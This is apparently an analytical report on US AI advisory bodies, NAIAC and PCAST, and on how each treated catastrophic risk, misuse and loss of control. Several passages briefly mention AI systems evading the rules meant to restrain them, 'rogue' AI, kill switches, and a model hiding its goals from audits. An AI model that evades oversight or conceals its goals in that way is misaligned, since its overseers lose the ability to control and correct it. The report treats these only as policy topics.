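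| Universities and non-profit research institutes (8) | David Danks (University of California, San Diego); Daniel Ho (Stanford); Ayanna Howard (Ohio State); Jon Kleinberg (Cornell); Ramayya Krishnan (Carnegie Mellon); Fred Oswald (Rice); Frank Pasquale (Brooklyn Law School); Janet Haven (Data & Society) |
| Other non-profits and labor (6) | Miriam Vogel, chair (EqualAI); Zoë Baird (Markle Foundation); Ylli Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project); Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO Technology Institute); Susan Gonzales (AIandYou); Trooper Sanders (Benefits Data Trust) |

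Academic members held 8 of the 27 seats, or 30%, compared with a third on NSCAI. The total includes the member from Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, but excludes Bajraktari, whose group, NSCAI's private successor, does research mainly to promote policies. Both classifications are debatable, and reversing either would change the total by one. At least five of the eight were working professors, whereas NSCAI's academics were all managers. The eight members' fields included computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, and none of them was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk.

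Industry had almost half the seats. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all built frontier models or invested heavily in companies that did. Clark's position was unusual because he had co-founded Anthropic with people who worried about the safety of powerful AI.

By early 2024 Baird, Bajraktari, Chakraborty and Pasquale had left. That September the U.S. Department of Commerce added four people: Aneesh Chopra of the health data company Arcadia, a former US chief technology officer; Beth Cobert, a former president of the Markle Foundation; Angie Cooper of the policy non-profit Heartland Forward; and Christopher Howard, chief operating officer of Arizona State University. Of the four, only Howard counts as an academic member, and none was an AI researcher. The committee again had 27 members, 8 of them academics. A separate ten-member subcommittee, which started work in 2023, advised on police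 use of AI.

The committee became more open over time. The Center for AI and Digital Policy complained that the committee had released nothing about its proposed recommendations around its February 2023 meeting, and called this a violation of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. From that summer, the committee met in public nearly every month and posted recordings or minutes of many sessions. Few outsiders submitted written comments. NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* page, which runs to January 2024, lists 14 from named people. Three came from copyright and news-media groups, and two were detailed warnings about catastrophic AI risk.

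### The 2023 report and Biden's order

The first-year report is dated May 2023 and became public on 22 June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). The committee counts 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions in it (NAIAC, 2024). The report's main proposals were about how the government should organize itself, pay for research and recruit staff.

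Five months later Biden signed Executive Order 14110. In NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the members set their proposals beside parts of the order under the heading "Adoptions to date". The matches vary a good deal in quality:

| First-year proposal | What Biden ordered | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A chief AI officer in federal agencies | A chief AI officer at each agency | Close |
| A council to coordinate policy on emerging technology | A White House AI Council | Partial: covers AI only |
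| A trial of NIST's AI risk framework in at least three agencies | Use of the framework by several agencies | Close |
| A large shared computing resource for AI researchers | A pilot version | Partial: the order credits a different body |
| Fewer immigration barriers for technical workers | A review of visa rules | Partial |
| A Digital Service Academy | Faster hiring of AI staff | Weak |

The members used the word "adoptions" loosely. For the computing resource, they quote a passage from the order that refers to past recommendations of a separate task force, which Congress had created to design that resource. The Digital Service Academy was originally NSCAI's idea. The chief AI officers are a better example, because the proposal was specific and the order followed within months. Trump's budget office kept the officers when it rewrote the rules for agencies' use of AI in April 2025. But the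 committee offered no evidence that Biden's staff took the idea from its report.

Some members disagreed with the report's priorities. In their *Member Perspective*, which Haven's institute, Data & Society, republished from the report, they welcomed many of the recommendations but wanted the whole committee to commit to a strategy based on civil and human rights. They asked for privacy legislation, audits, protection for workers hired and fired by software, and immediate work on policing. The statement was the only formal disagreement that NAIAC's members published on the committee's general direction. It concerned harms that AI was already causing and did not mention catastrophic risk.

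### October 2023: two papers and a statement

After the report, the committee reorganized around new topics, including the safety of generative AI and "AI Futures". The working group on AI futures held a public hearing on 3 August 2023. One witness, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, submitted *NAIAC written statement* (Bengio 2023). He warned in it that misuse could threaten democracy and national security within one to three years, and that loss of control could come "maybe in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty".

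He wanted national regulation and a treaty, and thought the first step should be talks with China. He also proposed that universities work openly on safety, while a network of independent, non-profit laboratories did classified research on defending against "rogue" AI systems. Governments in a coalition of democracies would pay for most of that network.

NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) draws on the hearing. One of its four findings is that AI may pose catastrophic risks, a term the members used loosely to cover election meddling and polarizing social media as well as bioweapons and cyberattacks. They noted that experts disagreed about whether superhuman AI was feasible and whether the dangers should be called catastrophic.

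The committee's treatment of loss of control is thin. The members wrote under "uncontrolled growth" that some people feared AI could act unpredictably, and they cited a Forbes Advisor page of AI statistics. They also warned that AI systems might find ways around the rules meant to restrain them, but cited a newspaper article about researchers who broke chatbots' safeguards, which is a different problem. Bengio's statement would have been a better source for both points.

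The section on solutions is stronger. It covers licensing and registration of some AI systems, outside verification, secure hardware and "kill switches" for rogue AI. The split between open and classified research comes from Bengio, whose Senate testimony is credited in a footnote, but the paper leaves out his dates and his priority for talks with China. NAIAC attributed most of these measures to experts without endorsing them, and NIST's archive lists the paper as "non-decisional", meaning it contains no formal recommendations.

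In NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (October 2023), the members proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team. It would catalog AI failures and weaknesses, test models, recommend fixes and coordinate the response to threats, including chemical and biological ones. For example, if a university laboratory found a string of text that made several chatbots explain how to produce a nerve agent, it would have one place to report it. The team could then check which other models had the same weakness, warn their developers and share the sensitive details with defense agencies.

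NAIAC modeled its proposed team on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency set up in the 1980s to deal with attacks on the early internet. That team was part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, and had basic capabilities within months. NAIAC wanted the Commerce Department to lead the new team, with support from agencies such as Defense or Energy. It also wanted a similar research center to house the team, because such centers can handle both classified material and companies' secrets. Carnegie Mellon, Krishnan's university, might have benefited, although the committee noted that several existing centers could do the job. In January 2025 NAIAC was still asking for a version of the proposal, which had become a global network of response teams.

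NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), published the same month, is the committee's best-known statement on the subject. It says that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society".

Existential risk usually means a threat of human extinction or permanent collapse, the extreme end of catastrophic risk. The members took no position on whether AI poses such a risk, and the published text includes no vote, dissent or reasons. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could agree with every word, which may be how 27 people from Anthropic, the labor movement and civil society groups could endorse it. But the committee warned only against letting existential risk distract from existing harms, not against letting existing harms crowd out preparation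 for worse ones, which shows that it was more worried about the first.

NAIAC's *In Support of the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023), issued in November, strongly endorsed an order whose safety rules covered both misuse and loss of control, so the committee was not opposed to action on catastrophic risk. The members praised the order's breadth and singled out its provisions for consumers and workers.

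### How the committee defined AI safety

NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to develop tests and standards for AI, though what it should test depended on what "safety" meant. In *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), the committee pressed for the institute to get funding quickly.

The committee held two expert panels on this on 5 March 2024. It thanked 15 people for their help, including academics, civil society researchers and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of them, unlike Bengio, was known mainly for warning about loss of control. Six members then contributed to the paper (Goldman, Haven, Ho, Llorens, Montgomery and O'Sullivan), but Clark did not. A quorum of the full committee approved the text, which includes no dissenting view.

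NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) defines safety as broadly as possible. The definition covers technical failures, such as a self-driving car that does not recognize a pedestrian with darker skin. It also covers "sociotechnical" problems, which arise from how people and institutions use a technology that may be working as designed, such as a language model used to write a fluent phishing email. The paper's historical examples are Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, disasters in which both management and engineering failed.

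This definition also includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but the members noted that experts disagreed about how much advanced models add to them. They judged the evidence for catastrophic risks to be "for now, largely speculative", citing two of their witnesses, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown. They defined alignment as making a system's outputs match its designers' intent and observed that it had proved hard to measure. They did not discuss what would happen if alignment failed in a very capable system.

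The members recommended that the AI Safety Institute work on a wide range of problems, from simple automated decision systems to frontier models and from near-term to long-term risks. They also recommended that the government fund much more research on measuring AI's risks, especially the sociotechnical ones. In support, they cited a survey in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI covered only what the system could do, and not how people used it or how it affected society.

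That figure is good evidence of a gap in research on AI in use. It does not show whether researchers were paying too much attention to catastrophe, since an evaluation of a model on its own may test for offensive language as easily as for help with bioweapons. The committee also reported that safety research of every kind made up only about 2% of AI research. The obvious remedy was to expand the whole field, and the members did ask for that. But the institute had a budget of about $10 million. A small agency that must cover every dimension of safety still has to choose what to do first, and the paper does not rank the options.

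### Present harms or future catastrophe?

The main reason for putting present harms first is that there is more evidence about them. A biased hiring program has identifiable victims, so officials can measure the damage, try a remedy and see whether it works. A regulator acting on a speculative danger may never learn whether the policy did any good. NAIAC wrote in its findings on future risks that near-term risks have already appeared, while long-term ones are "by definition" more uncertain.

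Work on present harms may also be the best preparation for larger ones. NAIAC thought many catastrophic risks were familiar problems "taken to their extreme". If so, an agency that learns to audit hiring software and investigate accidents is building skills it could use in a disaster, while an office devoted to rogue superintelligence would have little to practice on. Some critics of the industry also worry that talk of distant extinction lets companies look responsible while they avoid rules on the products they sell today.

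Bengio answered that governments need to do both. He listed bias and discrimination first among the risks to correct, followed by misuse and then loss of control. Larsen (2023), director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote to the committee the day before its October meeting that AI could threaten national security within 3 to 10 years. He conceded that past forecasts had erred in both directions, but thought the current pace of progress made it unwise to be confident that smarter-than-human AI was far off. He proposed a registry of advanced chips, licenses for new frontier models and a regulator with the power to pause dangerous projects in an emergency.

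None of those measures could be ready quickly. NAIAC's first report came 28 months after the statute that founded the committee, so a government that waits for firm evidence of a danger may run out of time to prepare for it. A government also cannot rely on learning from mistakes when the first mistake is irreversible.

The argument that work on current harms prepares us for more serious ones is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse. A team that tracks chatbot-assisted fraud will learn things that help against chatbot-assisted terrorism, but an audit for bias may not reveal that a system is hiding its goals.

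NAIAC offered no evidence that concern about the future crowds out concern about the present, and its own output suggests otherwise. Of the 33 documents in the archive list, NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), two are about future or existential risk, and one of those is the warning against distraction. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. Officials may behave differently from the public, because an agency with a fixed budget has to divide its testing staff's time between problems.

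The disagreement therefore depends heavily on timing. If dangerous systems are decades away, most of the money should go to addressing present harms now, but if Bengio's five-year figure was about right, preparation had to start in 2023. The committee left room to revise its view of the evidence by writing "for now," but it has published no reassessment since May 2024.

Two months before that paper, in March 2024, the State Department contractor Gladstone AI published *Defense in Depth*, a far more alarming report based on more than a year of work and interviews with over 200 people, including employees of leading AI companies. It warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". It proposed making it illegal to train models above a set amount of computing power without a license from a new agency, and suggested that the government urgently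 consider banning the release of powerful models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model. The government had commissioned the report, as headlines often noted, but it carried a disclaimer that it did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on computing power. The report's evidence was also open to criticism. Some AI company staff privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%, and Gladstone itself warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, though this was the more likely outcome even under the highest estimate. NAIAC's members cited TIME's story about the report in a footnote but did not discuss its proposals.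 The committee's company executives, professors and union staff would have struggled to agree on a position that a contractor with a few authors could take.

### The draft for Trump

The committee began preparing for a change of president before it knew who would win. A draft transition report was already up for discussion on 10 October 2024, according to NAIAC's *Meeting Agenda* (2024). The version for Trump has ten focus areas:

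| Focus area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Workforce | A summit with state and local leaders; simpler help for workers whom AI displaces |
| Public awareness | A national campaign on AI basics |
| Education | A version of NIST's risk framework for schools; "hackathons" to design teaching tools |
| Science | A strategy for federal research funding |
| Health | Safer use of patient data; lower administrative costs |
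| Government | A fully staffed White House AI office; shared testing of AI tools for agencies |
| Small business, entrepreneurs and nonprofits | A task force to collect advice and examples |
| Governance | Guidelines on model security; more money for the AI Safety Institute; international alignment |
| AI for the American people | A "moonshot" on a public problem that companies neglect |
| Law enforcement | A task force on AI-enabled scams, blackmail and stalking |

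In the draft, NAIAC tied these proposals to Trump's first-term orders on AI and did not mention Executive Order 14110, which it had strongly supported 14 months earlier. Trump had revoked that order eight days before the committee voted.

The members still supported work on AI safety, but for a different reason. They argued that without tests and benchmarks "the market for AI will struggle", because investors and users would not trust the products. They asked for a large increase in the AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget, which they compared with about $290 billion of venture capital investment in AI over five years. They referred to risks to national security and public safety without giving an example, and did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or existential risk.

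The draft also misstates the committee's origins, saying that Trump signed the National AI Initiative Act on 20 December 2019. He never signed it. The Act was part of a later defense bill, the NDAA that he vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI, and it became law when Congress overrode the veto in January 2021. The draft may have confused this with the previous year's defense act, which he did sign on 20 December 2019. The error suited the committee, which wanted Trump to see it as his own creation. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) and Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations for the new* (2025) both repeated the claim that he had signed the Act.

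The committee approved the draft on 28 January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues for the Trump* (2025). Vogel, the chair, praised the administration's early attention to AI and called the document the start of a dialogue. In March an unnamed person familiar with the report told Nextgov/FCW that the members had voted to finalize it and would send it to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, who would pass it to the White House. By then the eighth area had become "AI standards and governance". The person expected publication within days or weeks, but only the January draft appears to be public.

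Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 overlaps with the draft on popular ideas such as worker training, AI education, research computing and model evaluation. The two differ on NIST's risk framework, which NAIAC wanted to spread abroad. Under the plan, NIST was to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The sharper contrast is on catastrophic risk, where Trump's officials went further than the committee that was advising them. The plan has measures on both misuse and loss of control. NAIAC's members had trimmed their advice to suit an administration that they apparently expected to have little interest in such things, and they misjudged it. They could have repeated their own 2023 proposal for a team to deal with chemical and biological threats at no political cost. Across four documents, the committee's engagement with catastrophic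 risk looks like this:

| Document | Misuse | Escalation of war | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (October 2023) | Names it | Names it | Names it |
| *Creating Institutional Structures* (October 2023) | Recommends action | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| *AI Safety* (May 2024) | Names it | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Draft for Trump (January 2025) | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

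The third row is arguably a little harsh, because the members called for the AI Safety Institute to develop standards for frontier models and long-term risks, which would cover weapons and loss of control. But they did not propose a test for either.

### A committee without meetings

The terms of all the remaining first members ended in April 2025, according to the membership list in NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025). The terms of the police subcommittee's members ended in March 2026, and those of the four people who joined the committee in September 2024 run until September 2027. The Commerce Secretary may reappoint members for a second term, but the department does not appear to have announced any reappointments or new members since Trump returned to office. Unless it has appointed or reappointed people without announcing it, the committee has at most four members, one of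 them an academic.

NIST's public information does not make clear whether the committee is still active. On its page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated on 22 July 2026, NIST stated that no meetings were scheduled and asked anyone who wanted a list of current members to send an email. Under Biden, the committee's website listed members' names, posts and terms. NIST still invites nominations and has added that members may be asked for advice on topics in Trump's Action Plan, including innovation, infrastructure and international security.

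The committee's old papers are also harder to find. They used to be on ai.gov, the Biden administration's AI site. NIST now directs readers of its archive list to copies that outside archivists saved, and at least one document, on AI and American workers, is available only by email.

NAIAC can continue without a new law and must still report every three years. The next report is due in May 2027, counting from the year-two report of May 2024.

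## The president's science council and generative AI, 2023 to 2024

President Biden's science council, PCAST, took up generative AI in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. (Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images or molecules, in response to a prompt.) The council had 28 members, most of them from universities, and three co-chairs: Arati Prabhakar, who directed OSTP; Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Caltech; and Maria Zuber, a geophysicist at MIT. Biden had met the council on 4 April. He said he hoped AI could help with disease and climate change but also mentioned risks "to our society, to our economy, to our national security", according to remarks reproduced by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

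The council's working group on generative AI began with nine members. Five were academics. Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, co-led it. The others were the economist Jon Levin of Stanford, the physicist Saul Perlmutter of Berkeley, and William Press, who works on computer science and biology at the University of Texas at Austin. Four members came from technology companies: Bill Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft and a former NSCAI commissioner; Lisa Su, head of the chip company AMD; and Phil Venables, who ran security at Google Cloud. John Banovetz, chief technology officer of the manufacturer 3M, joined later, bringing the group to five academics and five members from industry.

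### The panels of 19 May 2023

PCAST held two expert panels on AI in San Diego on 19 May. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), summarize each talk but leave out the discussions that followed.

The first panel covered AI in science. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and NVIDIA, had trained a language model on all known viral and bacterial genomes. After further training on coronavirus variants from the first year of the pandemic, the model predicted later ones, including delta and omicron. It also generated variants that had not yet appeared. She presented this as a way to help vaccine and drug developers, but a list of plausible future variants might also interest someone who wanted to create a new variant. The minutes of her talk don't mention that possibility.

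Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, described AlphaFold, an AI system that had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. He said ethics and safety had been central to his company's work since 2010. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford wanted a national research effort to balance industry's growing dominance. She had served on the federal task force that designed one.

The second panel covered AI's effects on society. Sendhil Mullainathan, of the University of Chicago, wanted better ways to tell when a language model is failing, and noted that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about a law professor. The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT feared that AI would automate jobs without creating new tasks for displaced workers. He preferred a vision of machines that complement human abilities to one of machines smarter and more powerful than most humans, mainly for the sake of workers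 and because people cannot learn much from advice they don't understand. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, had sent AI-written letters about guns, health and schools to thousands of state legislators. She worried that such letters could create a false impression of public support for a policy.

According to the minutes, none of the six discussed extinction, AI-enabled weapons or loss of control, though members may have asked about them afterward. Eleven days later, Hassabis and Horvitz, who were both at the meeting, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

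### Five questions about disinformation

In its public notice, PCAST gave the working group the broad task of helping to assess "key opportunities and risks" of generative AI. It asked the public five much narrower questions: how people can check that a recording or picture comes from its claimed source, what should be done about malicious actors who use AI to manipulate beliefs, what could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation, how officials can still hear voters through "AI-generated noise", and how everyone can learn to recognize manipulation. The notice also mentioned bias, privacy and intellectual property, but not weapons or loss of control. Tao described disinformation and deepfakes as the group's initial focus and left open the possibility of later requests on other aspects of the technology.

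Anyone could send up to five pages by 1 August 2023. In *Invitation for Public Input on Generative AI* (2023), a team from Princeton, Oxford and GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, suggested using such software against manipulation and floods of fake messages to officials. The Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for computing researchers, thought no single fix would work. It wanted long-term academic research, clear records of everyone who had contributed to a piece of media, and lessons in healthy skepticism from a young age.

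Advocacy groups mostly wrote about democracy. In *Comments to the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, Weissman warned on behalf of Public Citizen that generative AI threatened "democratic integrity" and social trust. Accountable Tech (2023) and The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition writing jointly with the Anti-Defamation League, organized their replies around PCAST's questions. CAIDP replied the day after the notice appeared, mainly to remind the council of its duties under the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

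These questions gave the public little reason to write about catastrophic risk. But the notice also pointed readers to a broader request from OSTP, and the technology policy group Public Knowledge (2023) discussed the subject in its reply to that request. It wrote that superintelligence was a real possibility requiring consideration, and that warnings of extinction had "deep and broad resonance".

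The disinformation work does not appear to have produced its own publication. By April 2024, when the group finished its only major report, it had left the authenticity of images and video to others. That report was about drug discovery and new materials, but its list of outside experts includes Hany Farid of Berkeley, who studies faked images; Robert Chesney, a law professor who co-wrote an early paper on deepfakes; and people from the BBC, Microsoft and Adobe who worked on ways to verify where media come from. Their expertise suggests that the group consulted them for the disinformation work.

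### The report of April 2024

In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden gave PCAST 180 days to report on how AI could help researchers tackle large social and global problems and how they could use it responsibly.

Tao and Greene presented PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) to the full council at an hour-long online meeting on 23 April 2024. The members approved it unanimously, according to the minutes (PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2024). *PCAST Report on AI Features Social Sciences* (2024), by FABBS, a federation of behavioral science societies, describes the discussion as "engaged and enthusiastic". PCAST published the report on 29 April.

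The members' first concern was access to the most powerful models. A few companies owned these models, so other scientists could not easily study their flaws or check results that depended on them. Universities were also losing researchers to companies that paid far more. The members warned of an "AI monoculture", in which scientists rely on a handful of suppliers and miss answers they would have found with a different approach.

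PCAST asked for full funding of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data, models and technical help for researchers who cannot afford their own. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had started a two-year pilot in January 2024. The task force that designed the full version had estimated that it would cost about $500 million a year for six years, but Congress had appropriated no money specifically for it. Britain was spending £300 million on the first phase of a similar resource.

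At the April meeting, Dally warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI if it underinvested, and he called immediate funding for NAIRR critical. He was right that other governments were spending heavily. But NVIDIA sells the chips that most AI researchers use, and both NVIDIA and Microsoft had donated to the pilot. Like NSCAI's calls for more federal spending on AI, the recommendation could bring business to members' employers, though that does not make it wrong.

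The second recommendation was to give approved researchers more access to federal data. Some of these data are sensitive, so the members suggested technical protections such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to results to obscure whether a particular person is in the data. They wanted to expand existing trials, including the National Secure Data Service demonstration project. Other data raise security problems, such as military satellite images, which could help fire scientists make better predictions if declassified.

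Third, the council recommended more joint research among universities, companies and government laboratories. Its members cautioned that a company's commercial incentives might not match a project's public purpose.

The fourth recommendation concerned responsible use. The members suggested that agencies require a plan from grant applicants who intend to use AI. Applicants would assess risks such as bias, leaks of private data, irreproducible results and "potential harmful applications", and explain how people would supervise any automated process. A chemist planning to run a robotic laboratory, for example, might have to say who would watch it and how she would stop it from making something dangerous.

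Finally, the members wanted funders to encourage new ways of combining AI with human expertise, rather than automate as much as possible. *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (McKenzie, 2024) also highlights the idea that AI should support people and not replace them.

### New materials, and a doubt about them

The report covers seven areas of science, from semiconductors to cosmology. Its materials section shows both the promise of AI and the tendency to oversell it.

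A superconductor carries electricity with almost no loss, but practical ones work only at very low temperatures. A better one could make MRI scanners cheaper and power lines more efficient. Researchers have found nearly all superconductors by trial and error, because there are far too many possible combinations of elements to test and no reliable theory of which will work.

AI can narrow the search for new materials. Researchers train a model on known materials and use it to estimate whether a proposed crystal would be stable or break down. They can then use other models to predict useful properties of the stable candidates, such as the temperature at which one would become superconducting. Information about manufacturing helps rule out materials that would be too hard or expensive to produce. Chemists still have to make and test the remaining candidates, but they have fewer failures to work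 through.

The members' main example came from Google DeepMind, whose researchers had designed millions of new materials in 2023. According to the report, nearly half a million of these were likely to be stable enough to grow in a laboratory, but at the meeting Tao spoke of "millions" of new, stable materials that a laboratory could make automatically. Greene said that nobody in her field, which studies a class of materials that includes many superconductors, believed DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new ones. Tao agreed that laboratory experiments were the final test.

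She co-led the group that wrote the report, but the report does not mention her doubt. Outside chemists shared her doubt, including Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who examined DeepMind's list that spring and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

### What the members wrote about catastrophe

The most direct passage on catastrophic risk is a single paragraph in the section on life sciences. The members wrote that AI-powered protein design could lead to new toxins or more virulent diseases, by accident or on purpose. They called for "screening, monitoring, and prompt response mechanisms" to prevent this.

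The council's other references to misuse are brief. In the covering letter to Biden, it warns that "nefarious actors" could easily use powerful AI tools. In a footnote, it cautions against giving the general public AI tools for gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous, and in the findings it adds that such research would need more monitoring, regulation and supervision. It also supports limits on access to models and data with harmful uses.

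The council did not say how much current models could help an attacker, which agency should do the screening, or what any new regulation should require. Its only formal recommendation that touches on misuse, the plans for grant applicants, would not bind anyone working without federal money.

The members wrote a good deal about human supervision. They considered expert supervision of automated laboratories essential "for decades to come" because AI makes mistakes and because they wanted people to direct science. They worried that a system might give a wrong answer about a protein, for example. Although supervision is also relevant to loss of control, they did not consider a system that pursues a goal of its own or resists correction.

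| Route to catastrophe | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Names it | Warns of AI-designed toxins and pathogens; general calls for screening and oversight |
| Escalation of war | Leaves it out | Leaves national security to others |
| Loss of control | Leaves it out | Treats supervision as a remedy for errors |

The first rating is borderline because the members did ask for safeguards. But they called for screening without saying who should screen what, which gives an official very little to act on.

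### The question or the members?

One explanation for this thin treatment is that Biden had asked about something else. In slides shown in April 2024, PCAST described AI's broader effects as "beyond the scope of this report", and Tao told the council that the order had assigned subjects such as national security to other groups. Biden had indeed ordered a separate study of AI and biological threats, and work on DNA screening. When biosecurity came up at the meeting, Horvitz said that OSTP, the National Security Council and NIST would give input on new screening tools. OSTP released its screening framework on 29 April, the same day PCAST published its report.

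The other explanation is that the members thought extreme risks were remote or unimportant next to the benefits. They wrote that the scientific benefits of responsible use could outweigh the risks, and that "the greater risk would be not seizing the opportunity to lead". They expected AI that could fully replace people in real work to remain "largely in the realm of the far future", a forecast that has held up poorly. If they believed that, loss of control would have seemed distant too. Press told the meeting that AI tools could check their own work for bias with "no pride of ownership". That is a reasonable hope for ordinary coding errors, but self-checking would not help if a model was hiding something.

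Individual members were more concerned than the report suggests. Horvitz had signed the statement on extinction. In October 2023, the month of Biden's order, he and a Microsoft colleague found that AI could redesign known toxins so that many would get past the software DNA suppliers use to screen for dangerous orders. They worked privately with suppliers and others to improve the software, and published the results in *Science* two years later. In March 2024, Arnold, the council's co-chair, and dozens of other protein designers publicly pledged to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The council could have recommended the same rule for every federally funded laboratory.

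For biological misuse, the division of labor seems the better explanation, because the members knew about the problem and other officials were already working on it. Horvitz also had a good reason not to publish details of a weakness that suppliers were still fixing.

The wording of the request does less to explain why the report left out loss of control. Biden had asked how to use AI responsibly in research, and the members discussed automated laboratories and AI assistants at length, so they could have asked what would happen if such a system evaded its supervisors. The questions chosen in May 2023 also suggest the members' own priorities, because the group's task was broad and the order did not yet exist. Prabhakar and her White House staff may have influenced that choice, and disinformation was an urgent subject before an election year. Still, nobody at the April 2024 meeting is on record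 as objecting that the report left anything out.

### The research resource and the Genesis Mission

The White House celebrated the report on 6 May 2024, together with the first awards of computing time from the NAIRR pilot, according to WKNO's *NAIRR PCAST opportunities at the AI research frontier* (2024). Less than nine months later, Trump revoked both Executive Order 14110 and the order that created Biden's council. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's one-year deadline for responding to the report fell in April 2025, three months after the council's members lost their posts.

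The NAIRR pilot began on Biden's instructions, and NSF kept it running after Trump revoked them. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "lean and sustainable" way of operating the resource, and the next month NSF invited proposals for a center to run it. The word "lean" suggests something smaller than PCAST had in mind. A bill to give NAIRR a permanent legal basis, first introduced in 2023, was reintroduced in 2025. By the end of that year, Congress had neither passed it nor provided anything close to $500 million a year for NAIRR.

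PCAST deserves little of the credit for the national research resource. NSCAI had proposed the resource in its final report, a federal task force had designed it, and NAIAC had endorsed it. The pilot was already three months old when PCAST asked for its expansion. PCAST's endorsement may have helped sustain interest in the idea, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's decision.

The record on data access is similar. The Action Plan proposed an online portal for the National Secure Data Service demonstration, one of the trials that PCAST had wanted to expand. The proposal is a fairly specific match with PCAST's recommendation, but Congress had authorized the project in 2022, so agency staff had their own reasons to continue it.

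The largest later program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the Energy Department to build a platform that combines government supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models trained for science. Tao and Greene's group had imagined "moonshot" projects using the same resources, such as a model of the human cell or an organized search for room-temperature superconductors. The order's priority fields include biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, all close to subjects in the 2024 report. Climate change and the social sciences, which each had a section in that report, are not among them.

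PCAST wanted to spread AI resources widely, including to small institutions, and insisted that human scientists direct the work. The Genesis Mission is instead centered on the Energy Department and its national laboratories, and under the order, the department is to review robotic laboratories in which AI could direct experiments. The department already had supercomputers and had been planning large AI projects for years, so the program is consistent with PCAST's advice but probably does not result from it.

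The proposal for responsible-use plans had less success, and no government-wide requirement for them appears to have followed. PCAST had wanted agencies to model the plans on Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. The Trump administration abandoned the Blueprint and ordered changes to the framework.

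## The National Academies' 2025 study of AI and biological threats

PCAST could leave biological weapons to others partly because Biden had ordered a separate study of them. The National Academies published that study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025, seven weeks after Trump revoked the order that required it. It covers only one catastrophic risk, the misuse of AI in biology, but in far more technical depth than NSCAI, NAIAC or PCAST had attempted.

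### How a consensus study is made

A consensus study is a report in which a committee of experts answers a fixed set of questions and the Academies adopt the answer as their own position. The National Academies' *Our Study Process*, an official guide from the mid-2010s, describes the steps:

1. A sponsor, usually a federal agency, agrees on the questions, budget and schedule with the Academies' staff. The resulting "statement of task" limits what the committee may cover. A governing committee has to approve it, often asks for changes and occasionally turns a study down.
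2. The staff collect suggestions for members, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list. Members are unpaid. They disclose their interests in writing and discuss them at the first meeting. A conflict means an interest, usually financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. Holding a strong opinion is not a conflict, but the staff are supposed to balance opinions across the committee.
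3. The committee gathers evidence, deliberates and writes a draft.
4. Outside experts, whose names the committee does not know, criticize the draft. The committee must answer every comment but doesn't have to accept it, and one or two monitors judge the answers. The sponsor gets no chance to suggest changes.

Members try to agree on a single text, though any of them may publish a dissent.

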